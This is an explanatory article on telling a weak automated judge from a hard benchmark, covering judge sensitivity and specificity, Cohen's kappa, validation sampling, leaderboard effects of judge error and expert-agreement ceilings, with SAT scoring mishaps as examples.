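# Telling a weak judge from a hard benchmark: how automated grading is validated

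## Why can the same low score come from a weak judge or a hard benchmark?

In automated grading, a program instead of a person marks an AI system's responses. Developers and researchers measure these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks. A large benchmark holds thousands of them, far more than experts can mark by hand for every new system. The marking program may compare a response with a stored answer, run tests on submitted code, or pass the response to a language model that returns a verdict. The system's score is the share of responses the program accepts. A low score often means that the system is poor at the task, as most readers assume, but a faulty marker or faulty questions can also produce the same score.

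The SAT, the American college entrance test, has the same parts as an automatically graded benchmark. The student is the *system* being tested. Each question is an *item*, and the test maker's key supplies its *reference answer*. The *judge* is whatever turns a response into a mark, here a scanner that reads pencilled ovals and compares them with the key. A *gold label* is the verdict on a response that we treat as true, such as one from a mathematician who has carefully read the question and the student's answer. The reference answer and the gold label are easy to confuse. The test maker writes the reference answer before any student responds, and it may be wrong, so an expert's gold label for a particular response can differ from the key.

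The judge in an AI benchmark is usually a simple rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used a language model as judge (a "judge model"), and 13.0% used human raters. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

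### Four sources of a low score

The simplest cause of a low score is system error, where the question is sound, the answer key is right, the judge grades correctly, and the system's response is wrong. A benchmark is hard in the proper sense when such errors account for most of the marks systems lose on it.

Judge error is a wrong verdict on a response to a sound question. *Processing Glitch on SAT Forces Rescoring of Some Tests* (Klein, 2006) reported that correct answers on the October 2005 SAT were marked wrong, which lowered the scores of about 4,000 students, nearly 1% of those who sat the exam. Pearson, the company that scanned the sheets, told Education Week (2006) that damp might have made the paper expand and that the scanner could not read some faint or incomplete marks. Neither the students' mathematics nor the questions caused the errors. A rule-based checker fails similarly when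 it rejects "4.00" because the key has "4".

An item defect is a fault in the question or in its reference answer. A 1982 SAT question, for example, asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle of three times its circumference. The answer key listed 3. The College Board explained in Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) that the trip around the large circle adds an extra turn, so the answer should have been 4, which was not among the options. Even a scanner that worked perfectly could not credit a student who had understood the problem. The error forced the rescoring of 300,000 exams, as Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* recounts. Such defects are not rare in AI benchmarks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*,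 a collection of very difficult expert-written questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

The last source of a low score is a question on which experts disagree. The rolling circle problem is again an example. *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers, 1983), an investigation for the Educational Testing Service, concluded that the problem could be considered ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference. The small circle turns four times as seen by a stationary observer, but only three times relative to the line joining the two centres, which itself rotates once during the trip. Two competent people could therefore give the answer "3" different gold labels without either making a mistake. Such disagreement may be normal for ratings of tone or helpfulness. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025)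 studies rating tasks in which many items have more than one "correct" rating, although common practice merges the human ratings into a single gold label. In its experiments, the judge picked by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the judge picked by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) groups ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key and improper grading together as reasons to call a question invalid. This is convenient for cleaning up a benchmark but less useful for diagnosis, because a wrong key needs a new key, while improper grading needs a new judge and the old questions can stay. The paper also shows that a small share of invalid questions can distort a ranking. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1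 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared before the benchmark was revised, and second from the top afterward.

### Three situations that look alike

Complaints that "the scores are too low" or "the judge is unreliable" can refer to quite different observations. Their meaning depends on which part of the evaluation someone varied and which parts they kept fixed.

Suppose that many systems take one benchmark and every one of them scores low. The systems vary, while the items and the judge stay the same. All four sources remain open, because a common weakness of the systems and a common fault in the marking lower the whole table alike. Agreement among the low scores adds little. On PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, three frontier models scored between 7.5% and 13%, and then between 85% and 95% once experts had corrected the grading and removed flawed questions,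 according to Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

A different observation is that a judge disagrees with expert labels whichever system it grades. This comes from comparing verdicts response by response, and a particular system's lack of ability cannot explain it. The cause is the judge, the material it works from, or the experts. The scores need not be low, since a judge that accepts wrong answers also disagrees with experts, and its scores are too high. Disagreement alone also doesn't show that the judge is at fault. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the point formally: if one treats an annotator's label as the truth, the measured error rates describe how often the judge agrees with that annotator, which is not the same as how often it is correct.

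Then there is the case in which every judge does badly on a judge benchmark, a set of responses with gold labels that researchers use to score judges instead of systems. The original puzzle now returns one level up. The judges have become the test-takers, the gold labels have become the key, and a low score may again come from either. Two recent results have this shape:

- *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges identical packets of evidence and asked for verdicts on factual claims. Their accuracy ran from 72.0% to 85.0% on a dataset called FEVER and from 48.0% to 72.0% on another called AVeriTeC, so the best judge on AVeriTeC only matched the worst on FEVER.
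- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on the tool calls of AI agents. For one small agent model, six judges without access to the ground truth agreed with a programmatic reference 85% to 87% of the time on easy tasks and 69% to 73% on hard ones. (The narrowness of both bands partly reflects a scoring rubric that defaults to full marks.)

The judges did not change between the easy and the hard material, so something about the material causes the drop. The percentages don't show whether the hard material is more difficult to judge or has less reliable gold labels. A comparison with a human judge helps a little. BLiMP is a benchmark of sentence pairs, each meant to contain one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, but some pairs are faulty. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that automated validators found between 9% and 20% of the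 faulty pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. Part of the shortfall must therefore come from the validators. But the human still missed more than half of the faulty pairs, which suggests that the task itself is not easy.

### The expected pass rate

A short calculation shows why a score alone cannot separate these cases. It needs three quantities, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define for judges that return a plain "correct" or "incorrect":

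- θ, the true accuracy, is the share of a system's responses that are in fact correct.
- q1, the sensitivity, is the share of truly correct responses that the judge accepts.
- q0, the specificity, is the share of truly incorrect responses that the judge rejects.

Imagine 1,000 responses from a system with θ = 0.50, and a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. Of the 500 correct responses the judge accepts 90%, which is 450. Of the 500 incorrect ones it rejects 70% and so accepts the other 30%, which is 150. It has accepted 600 in all, and the system's score is 60% although half of its answers are wrong. In general the accepted responses come from these two groups and no others, so the expected pass rate p is the sum of the two contributions:

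p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the formula in this form. It follows from the law of total probability and assumes that each response has one true label, but nothing about how the judge works. Lee and colleagues state the one-label assumption in a footnote, where they take human disagreement to be absent or already resolved. For questions on which experts disagree, θ has no single value until someone sets a rule for resolving the disagreement.

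The formula has no separate term for defective items, but they affect the judge's error rates. A checker that applies a wrong key rejects correct responses, which lowers q1, and accepts responses that repeat the key's mistake, which lowers q0. With 16 bad reference answers among 99 questions, a system that answered every question correctly could score at most 83 out of 99, or about 84%, even if the checker compared every response to the key without error. The pass rate alone can't show whether the key is wrong or the checker is inaccurate.

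Now take a system with a pass rate of 30%. At least three quite different stories fit it exactly.

| What is going on | θ | q1 | q0 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, weak system | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Judge rejects 60% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 |
| Judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, and the system gets nothing right | 0 | any value | 0.7 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 |

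The same 30% score can call for different responses. If the judge is perfect, the developers need to improve the system. If the judge rejects 60% of correct answers, the system is already right three times out of four, and effort spent improving it would be misdirected. If the system gets nothing right, the 30% comes entirely from wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's sensitivity could then have any value, because there are no correct answers for it to accept or reject.

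Infinitely many other combinations fit the same score, because the formula is one equation with three unknowns. The score rules out some combinations, but the limits are weak. The pass rate is a weighted average of q1 and 1 − q0, so it must lie between them. If a judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, it can produce an expected score of 30% only if it accepts at least 30% of correct answers and at most 30% of wrong ones.

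A weak judge can also raise scores. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that makes both kinds of error inflates low accuracies and deflates high ones. The two effects cancel where true accuracy θ equals (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1). For the judge in the worked example, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, that point is 0.75, so the judge overrates every system below 75% true accuracy and underrates every system above it. Only a judge that errs mostly by rejecting correct answers will underrate systems across nearly the whole range of accuracy.

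### What uniform judge error does to a leaderboard

One might hope that a whole leaderboard would give the judge away where a single score cannot. Suppose the judge has the same q1 and q0 for every system. Collecting the terms in θ turns the formula into a straight line:

p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ

A system that gets nothing right scores 1 − q0, and a system that gets everything right scores q1. Every score falls between those two values. For two systems A and B the constant term cancels, which leaves

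p_A − p_B = (q0 + q1 − 1)(θ_A − θ_B)

The judge multiplies each true gap between systems by q0 + q1 − 1, a factor known as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe such a judge as a "linear filter". If the factor is positive, the systems' expected scores stay in the true order. If it is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so all systems get the same expected score.

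For the harsh judge with q1 = 0.4 and q0 = 1, the factor is 0.4. A system with a true accuracy of 0.50 scores 0.20, and one with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.36. The 40-point gap shrinks to 16 points, and even a flawless system would score only 0.40. Someone who saw this leaderboard without knowing how harsh the judge was would see a sensible ranking, no score above 40%, and slow progress at the top, just as they might with a very hard benchmark.

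The harsh judge preserves the systems' order only on average, and chance can more easily reverse a smaller gap. Two systems with true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 would score 0.32 and 0.36 on average under the harsh judge. With 200 items each, treated as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap. With a perfect judge, the expected gap would be 10 points, with a standard error of about 3.5.

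A stable ranking is poor evidence that the scores are at the right level. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, tested the stability of its ranking by estimating how often its automated verifier erred on each category of criterion, then injecting errors at those rates in 500 simulations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 stayed first and second every time, and only closely scored models in positions three to five changed places. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the leading score should have been much higher, because a judge that shrinks every score in the same proportion would pass the same test.

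Real judges also depart from uniform error, because their error rates can vary with the model being graded. Fiedler measured the factor q0 + q1 − 1 for the judge model Mistral Large on biology questions and got 0.09 when it graded one model and 0.38 when it graded another. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judge models assess software patches from 35 coding agents and checked their verdicts against test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of the failed patches from one agent and 69% of those from another. The broad ranking of the 35 agents held up fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.79, but close comparisons did not always hold up. One upgrade lowered the tested success rate by 0.4 points, while two of the judges recorded gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

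Small differences in a judge's error rates can make a better system score lower. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a new version of a product is truly 2.0 points better than the old one. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's outputs, the new version is expected to score 0.25 points below the old one. Adding test items would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

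### Why more scores do not help

Even if the judge's error rates are the same for every system, the leaderboard scores can't determine those rates. The scores of 0.20 and 0.36 could come from the harsh judge if the systems' true accuracies are 0.50 and 0.90, or from a perfect judge if they are 0.20 and 0.36. They could also come from a judge that accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones, if the true accuracies are 0 and 0.20. Each added system contributes one equation but also one unknown, its true accuracy, so the judge's two error rates remain undetermined however long the table grows.

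High scores are more informative about the judge than low ones. If the judge's error rates are the same for every system and one system scores 95% on a large benchmark, then q1 must be about 0.95 or more, so the judge cannot be rejecting many correct answers from any system. When every score is low, the scores give no such lower bound on q1, and this is when people most want to know whether the judge is at fault.

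The missing facts have to come from outside the table. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) says that gold labels are required to learn how often a judge falsely accepts or falsely rejects, and warns against treating a reliability coefficient computed from the judge's own verdicts as a property of the judge. Once such labels provide q1 and q0, one can estimate θ by solving the pass-rate formula for it. Responses whose correct verdict is already known can be used to test the judge directly, while expert review of the questions and keys can show whether the reference answer was wrong or the judge compared a response badly with a correct one.

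## How is a judge tested against expert labels?

The most direct way to learn a judge's sensitivity and specificity is to have experts mark some of the responses it has already marked and compare the two sets of verdicts. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the possible mistakes are in choosing the responses, deciding what the experts see, and reducing the comparison to a single number.

### Running the study

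A validation study draws its sample at random, or at least with known probabilities, from the pool of responses whose scores someone wants to trust. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a large-scale example. An automated engine scored about 9.7 million written answers to state reading tests, and a random sample of about 10% went to human scorers. Answers on which the engine had low confidence also went to human scorers, but the agency analysed them separately. The engine did poorly on those answers, so mixing them into the random sample would have made it look worse than it was overall.

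The test sample also has to exclude examples used to develop the judge. Developers often adjust a judge's prompt until its verdicts match the experts' on a few dozen examples, and agreement on those examples overstates how well the judge does on others. In Texas, the engine's makers trained it on most of an early batch of the random sample and tested it on the roughly 15% they had held back.

Next, the experts label the responses without seeing the judge's verdict. An expert who sees "incorrect" beside a long derivation may go looking for a mistake in it, and agreement then partly measures the judge's influence. Texas withholds the engine's score from its human scorers to keep the two scores independent. The experts also need the same instructions as the judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment in their users, gave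 both the same instructions. If the judge works from a reference answer, the experts may see it too, but they must be free to overrule it. Otherwise an error in the reference answer becomes an error in the expert label, and the judge gets credit for repeating it.

Experts will disagree on some responses, so the team needs a rule for handling those cases. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used the majority vote of three people on 1,200 answers to trivia questions. The individuals matched the majority 98.5% of the time, so one person labelled each of the remaining answers. In *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014), two raters reconciled their scores wherever they differed. Huang and colleagues kept both labels and compared the judge with each annotator in turn. All of these rules are defensible, but only if the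 team chooses one before it looks at the judge's verdicts. If two experts split on 20 of 200 responses, settling all 20 in the judge's favour instead of against it raises the judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Once each response has a gold label, it falls into one of four cells:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
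| Judge rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

### The measures

All the common measures of a yes-or-no judge come from these four counts.

- Accuracy, or percent agreement, is (TP + TN) divided by the total.
- Sensitivity q1, which many papers call recall, is TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity q0 is TN / (TN + FP).
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted responses that are in fact correct.
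- Cohen's κ is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often the judge and the expert each say "correct".

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare. A tutorial by UKP Lab (2014), a language-technology group in Darmstadt, describes two annotators who mark proper nouns in a text of 1,050 words. Each marks 30 words, but only 10 of these are the same. Their overall agreement is still 96%, because they also agree on the 1,000 words that neither marked, but κ is only 0.31.

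A validation study can report several measures of a judge's accuracy and still leave out the one that matters. *PreScam* (2026) is a benchmark in which systems predict how a scam conversation will develop, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether a prediction covers each action on a reference list. A human reviewer checked 199 of its verdicts. Agreement was 92.0%, κ was 0.774, precision was 0.935 and recall was 0.960. These figures don't include specificity, but it can be calculated from them because only one set of counts fits them all: 145 true positives, 10 false positives, 6 false negatives and 38 true negatives. The judge therefore accepted 10 of the 48 actions that the reviewer counted as missed, so its specificity was 0.79. At that error rate, a system that predicted nothing correctly would still score about 21%.

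### How a harder benchmark lowers κ

Suppose a judge has q1 = 0.8 and q0 = 0.9, and experts label 1,000 responses, of which 500 are correct. The judge accepts 400 of the correct responses and 50 of the incorrect ones. It agrees with the experts on 400 + 450 = 850 responses, so its accuracy is 0.85. The experts accept 50% of the responses and the judge accepts 45%. Two raters who accepted at those rates without reading anything would both accept 22.5% of the time and both reject 27.5% of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.50. That gives

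κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Now give the same judge a harder benchmark, on which only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct. It accepts 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones. Accuracy rises to 0.89. Precision is 80/170, or 0.47, so more than half of the accepted responses are wrong. Chance agreement is now 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764, and

κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53

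The judge grades correct and incorrect responses exactly as it did before, and only their proportions have changed. Accuracy is no better a guide, because a judge that rejected every response would reach 0.90 on the harder set and beat the real judge, even though its κ would be 0.

| Share of responses that are correct | Accuracy | Precision | κ | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
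| 90% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

The dependence is easier to see in a formula. With θ for the share of correct responses and p for the share that the judge accepts,

κ = 2θ(1 − θ)(q0 + q1 − 1) / [θ(1 − p) + (1 − θ)p]

The factor q0 + q1 − 1 is Youden's J. Everything else in the formula depends at least partly on θ, so the judge in the table has a lower κ on very easy and very hard benchmarks than on those in between.

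A judge's κ can fall from 0.70 on last year's benchmark to 0.53 on this year's because the new responses are harder to mark, or because the systems got fewer answers right while the judge stayed the same. The team can tell the two apart by comparing q1 and q0 on the old and new sets. If neither has changed, the fall in κ comes from the different mixture of right and wrong answers.

### Graded scales

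Many judges give points instead of a yes or no. Plain κ treats a 4 against a 5 as just as large a disagreement as a 0 against a 5. Quadratic weighted κ (QWK) penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference has a penalty of 1 and a five-point difference has a penalty of 25. QWK equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. With only two possible scores, it is the same as plain κ. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, note that QWK is the usual measure for automated essay scoring. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that weighted coefficients suit many tasks better but have values that are harder to interpret.

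Suppose experts use the scores 1 to 5 equally often, and a judge scores every response exactly one point lower than they do. The average squared difference between their scores is 1, the average expected by chance is 5, and QWK is 0.80. The correlation is 1. Yet every system loses a full point, so the benchmark looks harder than it is. The standardized mean difference measures this shift. It is the judge's mean score minus the experts' mean, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Here it is −0.71, which is very large by the standards of educational testing.

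### Which responses to label, and how many

Only the correct responses in a sample can be used to estimate sensitivity, and they are often a small share of the labels collected. If 10% of responses are correct, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 correct ones. If the judge accepts 16 of them, the estimate of q1 is 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the judge might be rejecting anywhere from 8% to 42% of correct answers. Specificity is estimated much more precisely because the same sample contains about 180 incorrect responses. If the judge rejects 162 of those, the interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.94. Narrowing the interval for sensitivity to about 10 points either side would require about 60 correct responses, and so about 600 labels.

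This is an awkward fact for anyone trying to explain low scores. The suspicion is usually that the judge rejects correct answers, which is a question about sensitivity, and low scores are exactly the situation in which a random sample says least about it. (The uncertainty also carries over into any score that someone later corrects with these estimates.)

A common remedy is to sample by verdict. In a pool of 10,000 responses, of which 10% are correct, the judge from the worked example accepts 1,700 and rejects 8,300. A random sample of 200 would include about 34 accepted responses, so the team labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. It should find about 47 correct responses in the first group and two or three in the second. Putting these counts directly into the table would give a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.65, when the true values are 0.80 and 0.90, and a κ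 of 0.45 instead of 0.53.

The counts need weights because each accepted response in the sample stands for 17 in the pool and each rejected one for 83. After weighting, the sample represents about 800 correct responses that the judge accepted and 200 that it rejected, which recovers the sensitivity of 0.80. The same weighting recovers the specificity of 0.90.

The benefit of an equal split depends on which error the team wants to measure. In this example, it cuts the standard error of specificity from about 2.2 points to 0.9. But it raises the standard error of sensitivity from about 9 points to 10, because the estimate now depends on two or three correct answers among the rejected responses, each counted 83 times. If the sample happens to include one more, the estimate drops by several points. A team that suspects its judge is too harsh should therefore use most of its labels on rejected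 responses. It can improve the estimate further by concentrating on rejected responses that a second judge accepted, provided that it also samples the other rejections and weights every group by its size in the pool.

The labelled responses should also come from several systems. In Li's comparison of coding agents, a team that had labelled only one agent's patches could have reported a specificity of 0.98 for GPT-6 Sol without knowing that it was 0.31 on another agent's patches. Spreading 200 labels over ten systems gives only 20 each, which is too few for separate estimates but enough to reveal a difference of that size. The labels should cover many questions as well. A judge tends to make the same mistake on different systems' answers to the same question, so 200 responses to 20 questions provide less information than 200 responses to 200 questions.

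An overall agreement figure can hide differences between categories of task. Huang and colleagues validated their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on two samples. In the first, which pooled all the chatbot behaviours their benchmark covers, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time. The second had 180 new responses from six systems, 20 for each of nine behaviours. Agreement was 82.2% overall, but it ranged from 97.5% on whether a chatbot invents personal experiences down to 70.0% on flattery. The human annotators agreed with each other on flattery 90% of the time, so the judge's low figure can't be explained by the concept being vague. The percentages for individual behaviours are rough because each is based on only 20 responses.

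### Right ranking, wrong scores

A judge can disagree with experts on many responses and still rank the systems correctly, or agree on most responses and still give a system the wrong score. Thakur and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in 2024, with models that are now old. They had eleven judge models and two simple text-matching rules mark nine systems' answers to 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short answers. They chose a task that was easy to mark so that disagreement among humans would not obscure the results.

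They found that judges with more than 90% agreement could still give a system a score more than 10 points away from the human score. On any one set of responses, the gap between the two scores is the difference between the shares of false positives and false negatives. It can't be larger than their sum, which is the rate of disagreement, so a judge with 92% agreement can be at most 8 points off. The agreement figures are therefore presumably averages over systems, and the large gaps come from systems on which the judge did worse. They also observed that one judge's deviation could differ a good deal from system to system. Gemma 2B, a small model, scored some systems above the human score and others far below it.

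They corrected for chance using Scott's π, which is similar to κ but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' combined acceptance rate. It separated the judges better than percent agreement did. Llama-3 8B, for instance, agreed with humans well over 80% of the time but had a π of only 0.59. Judges with π above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points of the human scores, but 5 points is still more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

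A judge with a lower π can still rank systems well. One of the text-matching rules accepts a response if it contains any of the reference answers as a string. Its π was 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine systems had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, with a π of 0.66, reached 0.98. Both ranked the systems about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, whose π was 0.87. Their errors were frequent but spread fairly evenly across systems, so the order barely changed.

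These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the nine systems ranged from a small Llama-2 model to GPT-4 Turbo and most of the gaps between them were wide. If the judge swaps two neighbouring systems, the rank correlation falls only from 1 to 0.98. But a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the last one needs the judge to put two such neighbours in the right order.

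Current models can also agree on how systems rank while disagreeing on how often they fail. Huang and colleagues had three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, make the same 89,866 checks, each for one unwanted behaviour in one response. The responses came from 26 systems and three variants of one of them. Every pair of judges ranked the systems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. But GPT-5.4 reported more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every system, by 2.1 to 12.8 points. For some systems, at least one of the two must be well off the true level, and we can't tell which from the rankings. This comparison is between judges, so it doesn't establish that human experts would rank the systems in the same order.

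If a team only wants to choose among clearly different systems, it is enough for the judge to rank them as experts do. To find out whether a benchmark is hard or its judge is harsh, the team needs to know whether the scores themselves are accurate, so it has to compare the judge's grades with expert labels on individual responses.

### Results from one task do not transfer to another

A judge may agree well with human labels on one task and poorly on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, built JUDGE-BENCH, a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled instances, and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o had the highest average κ on the yes-or-no and multiple-category datasets, at 0.28, though no model was best on every dataset. Its κ ranged from 0.84 on judging which response follows an instruction to −0.24 on a dataset about the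 safety of conversations. When the instruction-following examples were adversarial, its κ fell to 0.58.

Part of this spread has causes other than how well the models judge. The datasets differ in how common each label is, which changes κ even for the same judge. Some models refused to answer sensitive questions, and the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones, which pulls κ toward zero. On the conversation-safety dataset, individual human raters agreed with the combined human label at a κ of only 0.27, so the labels were a weak standard for testing a judge. Disagreement among humans does not explain GPT-4o's κ of 0.05 on Topical Chat, a set of dialogue ratings, because human raters reached 0.58 there.

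On graded scales, all the models matched non-expert raters better than expert ones. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, but they call this speculative. The models also agreed with people more closely about human-written text than about machine-written text, and a benchmark judge grades almost only machine-written text. The researchers recommend checking a judge against human labels for each task before using it. The models have since improved greatly, but the advice applies however good they are, because an average over many tasks doesn't show how well a judge does on a particular one.

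### Pass marks from essay scoring

Testing programmes had to decide how good automated scoring must be when they began to let software score essays. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service, sets out the evidence a programme should collect. Besides agreement with human scores, this includes whether the software suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalise across tasks and test forms, and how they affect subgroups of test takers.

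The numerical rules that testing programmes took from this framework appear in a later ETS study by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, and Liu and colleagues give the same numbers:

- QWK, or the correlation, between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- That agreement should fall short of the agreement between two human raters by no more than 0.10.
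- The standardized mean difference should be no larger than 0.15 in either direction.

The figure is 0.70 because at that correlation roughly half of the variation in scores (0.70 squared) reflects the scoring model and the rest is error. Liu and colleagues call the choice of thresholds for κ "rather arbitrary" and used a more lenient scale for their own low-stakes test.

The judge from the worked example would pass the first and third rules on the evenly split benchmark, with κ = 0.70 and a mean difference of 0.10. It would fail both on the benchmark with 10% correct responses, with κ = 0.53 and a mean difference of 0.21. A fixed pass mark for κ therefore makes most sense where the share of correct responses stays about the same from year to year. That may be true of a state's eighth-graders, but the share on an AI benchmark can change several-fold between generations of systems.

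Sampling error can change whether a judge passes, even on a single benchmark. In Huang and colleagues' first sample, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human annotators at κ = 0.71, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.76, so the judge met the first two rules. In the second sample, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73. The gap was still within the limit, but the judge's κ fell below the 0.70 threshold. The samples, of 90 and 180 responses, are too small to distinguish 0.71 from 0.65.

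The rule on mean difference is the most relevant to telling a weak judge from a hard benchmark because, as Casabianca and colleagues point out, an item looks more difficult when the automated scores are shifted down. But the limit of 0.15 standard deviations is too loose for pass rates. When 10% of responses are correct, the standard deviation of the gold labels is 0.30, so the limit allows an error of 4.5 percentage points. A judge's labels could give a pass rate of 14.5% when the true rate is 10% and still meet the limit. For benchmark scores, it is more useful to state the allowed error in percentage points.

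Automated scores that pass every rule can also still be poor. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question on which the automated scores had a QWK of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, both excellent. A third measure is how much the automated scores improve a prediction of the average mark that many human raters would give, and on this they achieved only 25% of the possible improvement.

The requirement for evidence on subgroups needs the least change to apply to AI benchmarks. Texas reports its engine's agreement with human scorers separately for each student group, because a good overall figure can hide a group whose essays are scored wrongly. For an AI benchmark, the groups are the systems being graded. However, the framework's guidelines were written for software that works alongside human scorers on high-stakes tests. A benchmark judge usually works alone, so its errors normally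 stay in the leaderboard score, while in Texas a person may still see an essay that the engine scored wrongly.

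## When every judge disagrees with the experts, are the judges or the labels at fault?

Sensitivity, specificity and κ are all calculated as if the experts' verdicts were correct. But on some tasks, experts disagree with each other about as often as a judge disagrees with them. If ten judges all fall short against the same labels, it helps to know how well a perfect judge would score against those labels before blaming the judges.

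### The expert ceiling

The *expert ceiling* is the highest agreement with expert labels that a judge can reach, given how much the experts disagree. It is easiest to calculate for graded scores. Suppose an expert's score for a response is the sum of the response's quality, as experts in general see it, and a random error specific to that expert. The single-expert reliability R₁ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. It equals the correlation between two experts' scores, because the scores share only the quality component.

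The average of k experts keeps all of the quality but only 1/k of the error variance. The Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability:

R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

A perfect judge, one that reports the quality with no error, still would not correlate perfectly with the experts' average, because that average retains some of the experts' error. Its correlation would be √R_k. This is higher than R_k, the correlation between two equally reliable panels, because both panels' averages contain error.

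*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling for datasets in which some items are harder to rate than others or have more ratings. If the derivation is right, the square of the ceiling should match the correlation between two separate panels. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters in each of four datasets into halves. The predicted and observed correlations were both 0.80 for a set of speech recordings and both 0.73 for a set of film ratings. The worst match was 0.26 against 0.30.

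*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the figures for SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence and three other qualities. Quality accounts for 0.559 of the variance in one expert's coherence scores, and error accounts for the other 0.441. Averaging the three experts' scores divides the error by three, to 0.147. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.559 / (0.559 + 0.147) = 0.792, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with it is √0.792 = 0.89. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, reached 0.57 as the judge.

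Noise in the labels explains little of that shortfall. Dividing 0.57 by 0.89 gives 0.64, an estimate of the judge's correlation with quality itself. Even if SummEval had a hundred experts instead of three, the judge's measured correlation would rise only to about that level. The judge also did worse than a single expert, since one expert's scores correlate at 0.72 with the average of the other two.

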